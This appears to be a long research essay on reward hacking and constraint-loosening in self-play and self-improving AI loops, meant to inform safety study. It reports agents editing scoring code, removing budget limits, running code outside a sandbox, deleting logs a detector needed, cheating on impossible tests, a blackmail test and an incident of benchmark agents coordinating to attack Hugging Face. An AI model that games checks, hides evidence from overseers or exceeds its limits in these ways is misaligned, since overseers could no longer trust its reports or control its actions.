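In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, as some backgammon and Go programs have done. The runs can last for hundreds of millions of games, and researchers can record when each new strategy appears, so self-play is a better test of timing than the program-repair studies.

Self-play also keeps pressure on an agent to find new strategies for as long as its opponent keeps learning, because an agent that plateaus will score lower as soon as the opponent improves. On a fixed task, it would keep its score. If prolonged pressure drives a search towards exploits, exploits should appear in self-play.

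### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, a game of hide-and-seek run at OpenAI. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. They can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders score +1 at each step if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. Neither team earns anything for using boxes or ramps.

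Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Team | Games before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both | from the start |
| Building a shelter out of boxes | hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing in with a ramp | seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the shelter | hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" on a box | seekers | 380 million |
| Locking the boxes as well | hiders | 458 million |

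The counts are approximate, and the last count comes from a Quanta Magazine article, *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last.

Of the six, only surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent can propel itself even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can move the box along with itself. The seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

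According to Packt Hub, hiders also used the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders ran away endlessly with a box unless the researchers penalized them for leaving the play area. The published accounts don't give the number of games before any of these exploits appeared.

### Late because it is an exploit, or because it is hard?

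Surfing appears in the table long after the ordinary strategies, but this may be for reasons other than its being an edge case. Until the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers could use one to climb in, so surfing gave them little advantage before about game 110 million. It then took another 270 million games to appear, probably because it requires a long chain of actions that is rewarded only at the end. Ordinary strategies with several steps were also slow to appear. The seekers needed 75 million games to learn to use ramps against shelters.

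A variant of the game shows how much timing can depend on difficulty. The hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it, but they never did. While the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in. This strategy took about 35 billion training samples to appear with no penalty for hiders who went near the walls, 70 billion with a penalty late in the game, and 140 billion with a penalty throughout. A small rule change therefore made the same strategy appear up to four times as late.

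Playing more games doesn't guarantee that agents will find an exploit. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls from the arena, the agents never got past the fourth strategy, so they never learned to surf.

Hide-and-seek is still an example of proposal drift, since the agents tried something late in the run that they hadn't tried early on. They did so because their earlier options had stopped working. The learning algorithm and the scoring stayed the same throughout, and the agents didn't become more willing to break a rule, since there was no rule against surfing. New strategies can run out even with constant competition. Baker and colleagues thought their agents would probably never get beyond the six strategies.

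### Evolved programs that beat the test

Evolutionary search usually has no opponent. It copies the best-scoring candidates with random changes, scores the copies and repeats, often for thousands of generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such searches producing something their designers hadn't expected. Three include some information about timing, but none gives the generation in which the exploit appeared.

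In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared "almost immediately". They braked so hard that the number representing the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

In the second story, GenProg, the program-repair tool, was evolving programs whose output had to match target files. After "several generations", many programs got perfect scores at once. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. That one change disabled the check for every candidate, which is the risk described in premise 5.

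The third exploit appeared later in its run. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop copying during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so they sometimes passed the test and copied faster afterwards.

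Ofria's filter helped produce this result by removing every organism that was detectably faster, so the only faster ones left were those that went undetected in the test. Some delay was likely, because recognizing a test is harder than copying faster. The brake controller, by contrast, only had to apply a very large force.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories can't show whether exploits usually appear early or late. The researchers also observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted, which is a reason to expect many exploits to appear early.

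### Language models that write their own exercises

Since 2025, researchers have used a form of self-play to train language models. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes problems that another copy, the solver, tries to solve. Both learn from the results. The approach removes the need for human-written exercises, but it lets the system change what its score measures.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter to check problems written by a model. The model proposes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs them to find the true output. The solver must then work out a missing part, such as the output. If the solver succeeds in a fraction $r$ of its attempts, the proposer gets a reward of $1 - r$, or nothing if $r$ is 0 or 1, so the reward is highest for problems that are hard but not impossible. A program enters training only if it runs without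 errors, avoids certain sensitive packages and gives the same output twice. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined measure of coding and mathematics. On tasks like those in training, the larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest had levelled off.

R-Zero, a similar system for mathematics, has no interpreter and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It rewards the proposer most when half of the solver's answers agree. But a question with a missing condition can also split the answers, so it may look like a good hard question.

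*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round and found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. These questions were sampled before any filtering, so the decline is direct evidence of proposal drift. R-Zero then filters the questions by how far the solver's answers agree, but this lowered the valid share further, to 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed.

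The solver's average mathematics score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 11.6 points below the original model's score by the tenth. Invalid questions caused at least part of the damage. When Li and colleagues repaired the 507 invalid questions in a training set of 1,273, the final score was 49.9 instead of 46.5. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the answers used for training also fell, from 79% to 63% in R-Zero and from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar system for images.

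### An exploit that only longer runs revealed

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) most closely matches the worry about long runs. A solver tried to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. For each theorem still unproved, a proposer wrote a related practice problem. The main run lasted about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier experiments, and Bailey and colleagues say they saw the problem at all partly because the run was so long.

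When rewarded only for difficulty, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted statements, many of which joined several claims with "or". Fewer than 10% of the original theorems had this form, but eventually almost all the practice problems did. After about 4 million proof attempts, the proposer began to produce many more problems that the solver could solve, but these did little to help the solver with the real theorems.

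This may have happened because the useful practice problems had become too easy. In a separate run where the proposer didn't learn, the supply of suitable problems shrank as the solver mastered them. Training could then push a proposer that learns toward other sources of difficulty, such as convoluted statements. This roughly follows from the first three premises, but Bailey and colleagues didn't test whether the shortage caused the exploit.

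The researchers added a "guide", a fixed copy of the model that scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity, and the problems stayed normal throughout the run. They estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it, so the exploit reduced performance only modestly. Both figures are well above what the solver achieved with no practice problems.

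### What separates collapse from stability

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards the same and changed only which problems could enter training. Their solver predicted the output of Python programs and started at 14% accuracy. In three runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, and accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%. In four runs without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%, even in two where the solver's reward depended on the true output. Those two failed because the training set filled with programs whose output was ambiguous.

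In the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, it earned nearly the maximum reward while getting almost nothing right. Partial failures of the filter were harder to notice. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate validation problems held up until the filter let through a much larger share.

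The exploit in Lean did so little damage partly because Lean's checker gave the solver no credit for false proofs, a protection that R-Zero lacked. The proposer could waste the solver's training time but couldn't train it to produce false proofs.

Other runs have stayed stable. Li and colleagues built a version of R-Zero that rejects invalid and repeated questions. After ten rounds it scored 5.8 points above the original model, its best result of any round. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, was still improving after five rounds. More rounds therefore don't always lead to collapse, although ten rounds is still a short run.

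All these systems retrain the model as they run. The agent in autoresearch isn't retrained, so any drift in its behavior would have to come from what it reads or from the options it has left.

### Less refusal of harmful requests

Bad exercises mostly make a model worse at mathematics or coding, but self-play can also weaken its safety training. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". A few examples can't show a trend, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) later tracked safety during training in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps, tested the models with harmful requests every ten steps, and found that the share of safe responses tended to fall.

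*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three models for 500 steps under two self-training methods, including Absolute Zero. At the start, the models refused 96–99% of harmful requests. This rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, then levelled off at about 70–75%. The paper warns that longer training would probably reduce safety further, but in its own results most of the loss came early, and safety declined more slowly after that.

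### Can an opponent repair the weakness?

Competition can also partly remove exploits. In hide-and-seek, after roughly 80 million more games, the hiders learned without help from the researchers to counter surfing by locking the boxes before they built a shelter. But small teams often didn't have time to lock every box, and the hiders' average score kept falling even after they learned the defence. The quirk in the simulator also remained, so any unlocked box could still carry a seeker.

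In self-play, an opponent has an incentive to counter an exploit only if the exploit loses it points. Hiders, for example, learn to stop seekers from surfing because they lose when seekers surf. But when a language model's proposer and solver can both earn rewards from bad questions, neither has an incentive to fix them. Pu and colleagues found that without the filter, a proposer rewarded according to the true outputs made an agreement-seeking solver collapse faster, because the proposer's clean, well-structured problems made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer.

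An ordinary improvement loop has no opponent that loses when a reward hack succeeds, so the owner has to counter the hacks or build a second loop that attacks and repairs the checker. Lehman and colleagues' stories suggest that the owner's fixes sometimes work. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that exploited errors in the simulated physics to swim and jump impossibly well, and after he fixed the errors, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. Fixes were less successful when William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms in the same place, and after the physicists corrected their model, it found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, so they ended the collaboration.

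## When loosening a constraint becomes the cheapest gain

Most of the exploits described so far relied on a flaw in the scoring. A loop can also raise its score by loosening a limit that its owner set on purpose, such as a time limit, a spending cap or a required safety check. The higher score may be accurate. For example, a language model that trains for ten minutes instead of five usually predicts text better, but the owner wanted to know how well a model could do with five minutes of training.

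### What a limit costs

A constraint is *binding* if the loop could get a higher score without it. A speed limit of 200 km/h doesn't bind a driver whose car can only reach 150. The *shadow price* of a constraint, a term from economics, is how much the best achievable score would rise if the constraint were loosened by one unit. A constraint that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero.

Suppose a loop controls two quantities, $x$ and $y$, and tries to maximise

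$$(10x - x^2) + (4y - y^2), \qquad x \le 3 .$$

Here $x$ could be the hours of computing a program may use, and $y$ the amount of tuning it has had. The first part of the score rises until $x = 5$, so the loop first raises $x$ to its limit of 3. Raising $x$ further would add $10 - 2x = 4$ points per unit at that point. The loop then works on $y$, which adds $4 - 2y$ points per unit.

| $y$ | Score | Gain per unit from raising $y$ | Gain per unit from moving the limit on $x$ |
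|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 24.75 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 4 |

At the start, loosening the limit and making honest improvements within it are equally good. The limit's shadow price, the gain from loosening it by one unit, stays at 4 throughout. The gain from honest improvements falls to zero, so by the end only loosening the limit produces any gain.

The rate of 4 holds only for small moves. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 gains three points, raising it from 4 to 5 gains one more, and after that the limit no longer binds. So gains from loosening a constraint can run out too.

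A shadow price can also change during a run. If the score had an extra term $xy$, the shadow price would be $4 + y$ and would rise to 7.5 as the loop improved $y$. The shadow price of a time limit might rise in the same way if the loop discovers larger models that need longer training. If the loop instead finds ways to make the program faster, the shadow price may fall.

The example assumes that the loop can change the limit and that the score leaves out the harm of exceeding it. If the limit is in a file that the agent can't edit, the shadow price may still be 4, but no proposal can raise the score by moving the limit. If the score deducted five points for each unit beyond the original limit, moving the limit would never raise the score. If it deducted two, moving the limit would become the better option once $y$ passed 1.

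An agent's reluctance to break a limit could have the same effect as a deduction. An agent that treated breaking a limit as losing two points would respect the limit early in the run and break it later, although its willingness had not changed. This is perhaps the clearest theoretical reason to expect violations late in a run, but it applies only if the agent compares its options and prefers the larger gain. Autoresearch keeps any change that improves the score, so if its agent happened to loosen a limit as early as round 3 and the score improved, the loop would keep the change.

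### Drift in organizations

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar process in organizations such as shipping companies and chemical plants. People work within three boundaries. Past the first the organization loses money, past the second the workload becomes intolerable, and past the third there are accidents. Managers push work away from financial failure and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures tend to move work towards the third boundary. People vary how they do things from day to day, and under constant pressure these small variations add up to a drift in that direction.

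Layers of protection can hide the drift, because breaking one has no visible effect while the others hold. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made separate decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, and each decision made sense on its own.

An improvement loop resembles such an organization in that a safety margin looks like waste to whoever is measuring only output. But staff can see near misses and may be hurt in an accident, so they have reasons to pull back, while nothing makes a loop pull back unless its score includes the harm. A loop also needn't drift gradually, since a single edit can remove a limit completely. However, people in Rasmussen's organizations often don't know where the boundary is, whereas many of a loop's limits are lines of code that the owner can stop the loop from changing. His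 account suggests what to look for, but it isn't evidence of how often loops behave this way.

### Budgets, time limits and logs

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early loop in which a language model rewrites the program that calls it. This program, the "improver", prompts GPT-4 for better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best one. STOP then applies the improver to its own code, so each round's improver produces the next.

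The researchers limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function. When they stated these limits without strictly enforcing them, most programs obeyed at first. But programs that ignored the limits performed better, so the loop selected them. GPT-4 also often left the written limits out when it revised the improver, describing this as "simplification". In one proposal, it tried to give itself a higher limit.

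STOP fits the argument better than the other early cases because violations became more common during the run. At first this was a selection effect, since most proposals obeyed the limits but the score favoured those that didn't. Once a selected improver no longer contained the limits, its successors could also inherit that omission, leading to proposal drift. However, this didn't require a long plateau, since the runs lasted about ten rounds at most and ignoring the budget would have improved the score from the first round.

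Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model would disable a safety restriction. They had GPT-4 write 10,000 independent revisions of the *original* improver, which ran new code inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain any damage. In 0.42% of the revisions, some code would have run outside the sandbox, compared with 0.12% for the weaker GPT-3.5. The rates were slightly higher with a warning added (0.46% and 0.17%), though the difference could be chance. In its comments, GPT-4 gave efficiency or a similar reason for the change.

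These percentages describe the first step of a run, so they can't show whether the risk grows over later steps. Even if the risk stayed at 0.42% per attempt, a loop would have about a 50% chance of making at least one such proposal within 165 attempts.

The AI Scientist is a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments exceeded a time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. Its developers write in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that it changed the limit from two hours to four after reaching it. Whether an experiment reaches the limit depends on how slow it is, not on how many came before it. The runs were also short. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) lists settings for one version that allowed at most five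 experiments, with up to four further attempts after an error.

The same system also caused trouble unrelated to constraints. In one run it kept starting new copies of itself until a person stepped in, and in another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. These were ordinary bugs in a system with very little isolation, and they didn't raise any score.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting versions. In one experiment, its developers wanted it to stop hallucinating tool use, such as reporting the result of a tool it had never run. They scored each version on only three programming tasks, because an agent that hallucinates on one is likely to do so on others. According to the survey by Pu and colleagues, one version improved its score without correcting the behaviour, by removing log entries that a hidden detector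 needed. This made the problem harder for the owner to see, and any later version built on that one would have inherited the change. A single case can't establish a trend, but an audit of this system's main runs, described below, found that many questionable edits came early.

### Two newer tests

*RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that Google ran on a recommendation model already in use. The loop completed 41 experiments in about two days and raised the main ranking score by 20%. In a live test, the new model also increased user satisfaction by 3.77%, so a large part of the improvement was real.

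In an exploratory session, the system found it could raise its score by making the evaluation easier. The model normally had to pick the right item from among thousands of wrong ones, and the system cut the number of wrong ones to about an eighth. A person noticed and reversed the change. This session wasn't part of the long run, so we can't tell from it whether such changes come early or late.

The long run is more informative about plateaus. After its best result, at idea 40, the system turned to tiny adjustments that all made the model worse, and the loop undid them. In extended sessions it also sometimes retested ideas that had already failed. If a shortage of legitimate gains were going to push this system to loosen constraints, it should have happened during the plateau, but Pan and colleagues describe only wasted effort. Their loop may have blocked some shortcuts, because it kept a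 change only if several secondary measures also stayed above a threshold.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents interfere with scoring when nobody asks them to. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks and told them to improve the result. The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including the scoring program. The agents tried to change the scoring in half of the episodes, but never read the test data during training. No tampering succeeded when the researchers computed the score from a protected copy of the program, but this protection increased the typical running time by 25–31%.

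The experiment counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt, whatever its purpose, so the figure of one half may include harmless edits. But reported scores were often well above the true ones when the program was unprotected, so at least some edits weren't harmless. The experiment also used two kinds of agent in equal numbers, so one kind may have edited the program every time and the other never. Both language models were small and old, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

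Each episode started from a fresh workspace, so these attempts came at the beginning of a task, not after a long decline in honest gains. Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that tried both to change the scoring and to read the test data. Protecting only one left the other completely open and just as rewarding to exploit, and every attack succeeded until both protections were in place.

### Constraints inside the agent

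Some constraints exist only in the agent's behavior, such as refusing a harmful request or asking before it deletes something, so an owner can't protect them by locking a file. A loop can weaken them whenever it changes the agent's memory, tools or weights.

Shao and colleagues, who also tracked the loss of safety during self-play, call this kind of change *misevolution*. They found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and that the agents introduced security weaknesses when they made and reused their own tools. This happened even to agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

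Selection can cause misevolution if a score counts every refusal as a failed task, because reducing caution then raises the score. Misevolution can also happen without selection. If dropping a safe habit wouldn't change the score, the loop doesn't select for or against the habit, so it can disappear as a side effect of some other change.

In one of the follow-ups described in the survey by Pu and colleagues, Zhao and others gave a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o a memory of past tasks while keeping its weights fixed. Memories of carrying out harmless tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions. When its memories were of refusing requests, it was safer but also turned down more legitimate ones. The direction of the change depended on what the agent remembered, so a longer run doesn't necessarily make an agent less safe.

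SEABench, by Das and others, followed agents while their supporting software evolved, and found both better task performance and new safety failures. The tests deliberately stressed the agents, so they show what can go wrong more than how often it does. In another test, agents that stored users' claims were more likely to flatter those users in later sessions. Most of this research covers a limited number of updates, and Pu and colleagues list the lack of longer observation periods among the main gaps.

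### One weakened check, many later changes

Unlike an ordinary bad change, one that weakens a check also lets in other bad changes later. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is bad but would raise the score, and that a check stops 90% of these. Over 400 rounds, the loop keeps 0.4 bad changes on average. If a change in round 50 weakens the check so that it stops only half, the loop keeps an average of 1.75 bad changes over the remaining 350 rounds instead of 0.35, an increase of 1.4. If the check is weakened in round 390 instead, the increase is only 0.04.

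Weakening a check therefore does the most harm early in a long run. In a run of 4,000 rounds, the weakening in round 50 would let in about 16 extra bad changes. Each later round would carry five times the original risk, even though the proposals would be no worse than before. If the same check also guards against further weakening, the risk can keep rising.

An agent's *harness* is the software that connects a language model to its tools, memory and instructions. Changing the harness affects how the agent will behave in future, so *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating each change like a change to safety-critical code. Every proposal should state what the change must preserve, what evidence would count against it and how to undo it.

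Such a change can appear within a few generations. In the poisoned-benchmark experiment on Hyperagents described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), the instruction to skip certificate checks had appeared by the third generation in one run and by the second in the other. Agents that evolved on a clean benchmark from the start kept the check.

The weakened check can also be the scoring itself. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an evaluator and the skills it judged evolved together. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost everything, while a separate score for the skills went up.

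The broadest evidence on how long such changes last is in Wang, Zhang and Shao's *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026). They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check the changes from published runs of several self-improving systems for edits that broke obligations such as keeping accurate records, staying within permissions and following the set procedure. It flagged at least one edit in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 74% of Hyperagents' iterations. The rates for other systems ranged from 18% to 85%.

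These percentages are rough. In a test with planted edits, Luna found 75% of the tampering but flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The planted harmless edits were in the same places as the tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. The obligations are also broad enough to include careless record-keeping.

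Where the edits occur also matters. In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Hyperagents*, 2026) kept the evaluation procedure fixed and didn't let the agent change how the system chose which version to build on. Yet 59% of the edits that Luna flagged in that system concerned evaluation. Some of these may have affected only the agent's own tests, not the official score.

Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents ran for 80 to 100 iterations, and some edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents. On average, these agents carried 3.5 flagged edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents. The number grew over the runs, as it would even at a constant rate per iteration. Systems that ran for 20 iterations or fewer accumulated very few. Wang and colleagues conclude that tampering is not just a late-stage problem, and their data are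 more consistent with tampering that starts early and is passed down to later agents than with a sudden turn to bad behaviour after a plateau.

A check can also fail without anyone weakening it. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that rejects any change to an agent if a previously solved task stops working. In one run, five similar changes in a row passed this check, but the next caused a 14% drop in performance. Small problems had built up without any single change breaking the rule. One possible cause is that the system counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds in just one of two attempts. A task whose success rate falls from 90% to 70% still passes this test 91% of the time.

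## What agents do when they are stuck

Many of the flagged edits in self-improving agents came within the first few iterations, so a long series of failures can't explain them. Premise 4, that an agent becomes more willing to hack the score or loosen a constraint as it keeps failing, could still hold for agents that do get stuck.

When an agent keeps failing, several things can change at once. The record of failures grows in its *context*, the text a model reads before it acts. The agent also learns more about what the score rewards from the feedback on each attempt, so it may find a hack that it would have used from the start if it had known how. The instructions may also become more insistent, for instance if the agent is automatically told to try again after each failure. Premise 4 in its strict form requires the failures themselves to make the agent more willing to cheat. But as the shadow-price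 example showed, an agent can start cheating late in a run without having become more willing to.

### A signal that rises with each failure

The best evidence that failure itself matters comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed them. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a distinctive pattern, or *vector*, for each one. They stress that these patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

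Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a coding task in which Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It spiked when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only because the test lists shared a mathematical property, and weakened once the shortcut had passed the tests.

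The researchers then strengthened or weakened these patterns, a method called steering, while Claude worked on similar impossible tasks. Claude cheated more often when they strengthened "desperate" and less often when they strengthened "calm". Steering had the same effects on how often an early version of the model used blackmail in a test where it learned that its employer was about to replace it. Without steering, that version used blackmail 22% of the time.

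When "desperate" was strengthened, Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. An owner who searches a log for signs of frustration could therefore miss the change.

These results support premise 4, but the researchers chose how strongly to steer, so the experiment can't show how much cheating the natural rise produces. The vectors also track the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting mood. If a failure in round 40 affects what an agent does in round 300, it probably does so because the model reads about it again, and a shorter or more neutral record might remove the effect. But the "desperate" vector also became active deep in a coding session when Claude noticed that it was using up its budget of text, so a long run could trigger it even if the work was going well.

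*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the vector may track the situation of having no way forward, which people happen to describe in the language of desperation. In one example from Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. The desperation signal rose during genuine attempts, dropped when the model settled on a trivial answer, and rose briefly when it doubted that the answer would be accepted. Signals for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

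Peiris argues that the situation could produce both the signal and the cheating. The steering results show that the vector plays a causal role, but steering might work by changing how the model represents its situation. To help settle this, Peiris proposes checking whether internal features linked to reward hacking become active before or after the "desperate" signal rises. The same safety report found that, in tests of destructive actions, strengthening positive emotions made the model do more damage, while strengthening negative ones made it stop and think, which complicates any plan to keep agents in a good mood.

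Both readings predict more cheating on an impossible task. But if the signal tracks the lack of a way out, it might stay low on an ordinary plateau, where the agent can keep the current program and report that it found nothing better.

### Learning what the score rewards

Feedback alone can lead a model to a hack that it would almost never try at first. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) showed this with four older OpenAI models. In the main task, a model had a checklist of research work it had not done and could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist to make the work look complete. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, was asked to reflect on how to improve, and tried again with the earlier attempts still in its context.

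The smallest model, GPT-4o mini, never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with feedback. For the other three models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. Having more attempts per run can't explain the increase. GPT-4o mini's zero in 10,000 means its true rate is unlikely to be above 0.03%, and even at that rate, ten independent attempts would produce a falsified checklist only 0.3% of the time.

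The models' proposals clearly drifted without any retraining. But a model can infer from a low reward for an honest report that the score doesn't reward honesty, and the request to reflect prompts it to try something else. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a greater willingness to deceive from a better understanding of the score. In a harder task, which the researchers gave only to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the only hack was for a model to edit the function that calculated its reward. Neither model did this through reflection without further training.

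A growing context can also distort a score even when nothing has failed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays for five rounds while another copy scored them and suggested changes. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A third copy, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones.

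The judge's scores diverged from the human readers' when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, more so with three shared rounds than with one. When one of them saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan, He and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the marking guide in the same ways. The effect was weaker in GPT-4. This is a reason to give the judge a fresh context each time in a loop that uses a language model as its judge, but it offers little evidence about how agents respond to failure.

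### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by giving agents programming tasks they could not pass honestly. It took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter coding problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same code. The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw, so any agent that passed had cheated.

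GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized a particular test or returned a different answer on the second call.

The experiment also compared allowing one submission with allowing several, with feedback. Averaged over all the models, the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks was 33% with one submission and 38% with several. If each of ten submissions had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, agents would have cheated in 98% of runs. Whether an agent cheated evidently depended much more on the model and the task than on the number of rejected submissions.

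That comparison may understate the effect of failure, because agents could read and run the tests before submitting. Some "first" submissions probably followed private failures. Still, most of the cheating didn't require repeated official rejection. Agents also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, though we would expect less cheating on those tasks if a long struggle were the main cause. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini suggest that even a cheat takes time to work out in a complicated program.

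The wording of the instructions could greatly change how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

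### Rising pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) combines repeated failure with growing pressure. Its 5,874 simulated tasks cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the self-copying of AI systems. In each task, an agent can choose between a safe tool and a harmful one that would do the same job. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause, but the safe tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the agent is not at fault.

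The agent then receives up to 12 messages pressing it to finish, each more insistent and from a more senior sender than the last. Some stress a deadline or a shortage of money or computing resources. Others offer the agent more power or threaten its survival, and some are about whether anyone is evaluating it.

All the models the researchers singled out chose the harmful tool more often under high pressure than under none. The rates rose with the intensity of the pressure, more steeply for some models than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 79%, and o3 had the lowest.

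By the twelfth message, an agent has also seen the safe tool fail more often than at the first, so a rise in harmful choices from message to message could come from the pressure or from the repeated failures. Each message also gives the agent another chance to pick the harmful tool, which ends the run, so the total share of runs ending that way would grow even if the chance per message stayed constant. At a constant 12% per message, 78% of runs would end that way within 12 messages. The comparison with runs without pressure is more informative, since it suggests that the messages do more than give the agent extra chances.

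Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name had an even clearer effect. With the tool's description and the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. In a loop, the agent often chooses the name itself. In STOP, for example, GPT-4 described its removal of the budget limits as "simplification".

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret data as proof. An estimated 30–40% of these tasks are impossible, which the benchmark's designers hadn't intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

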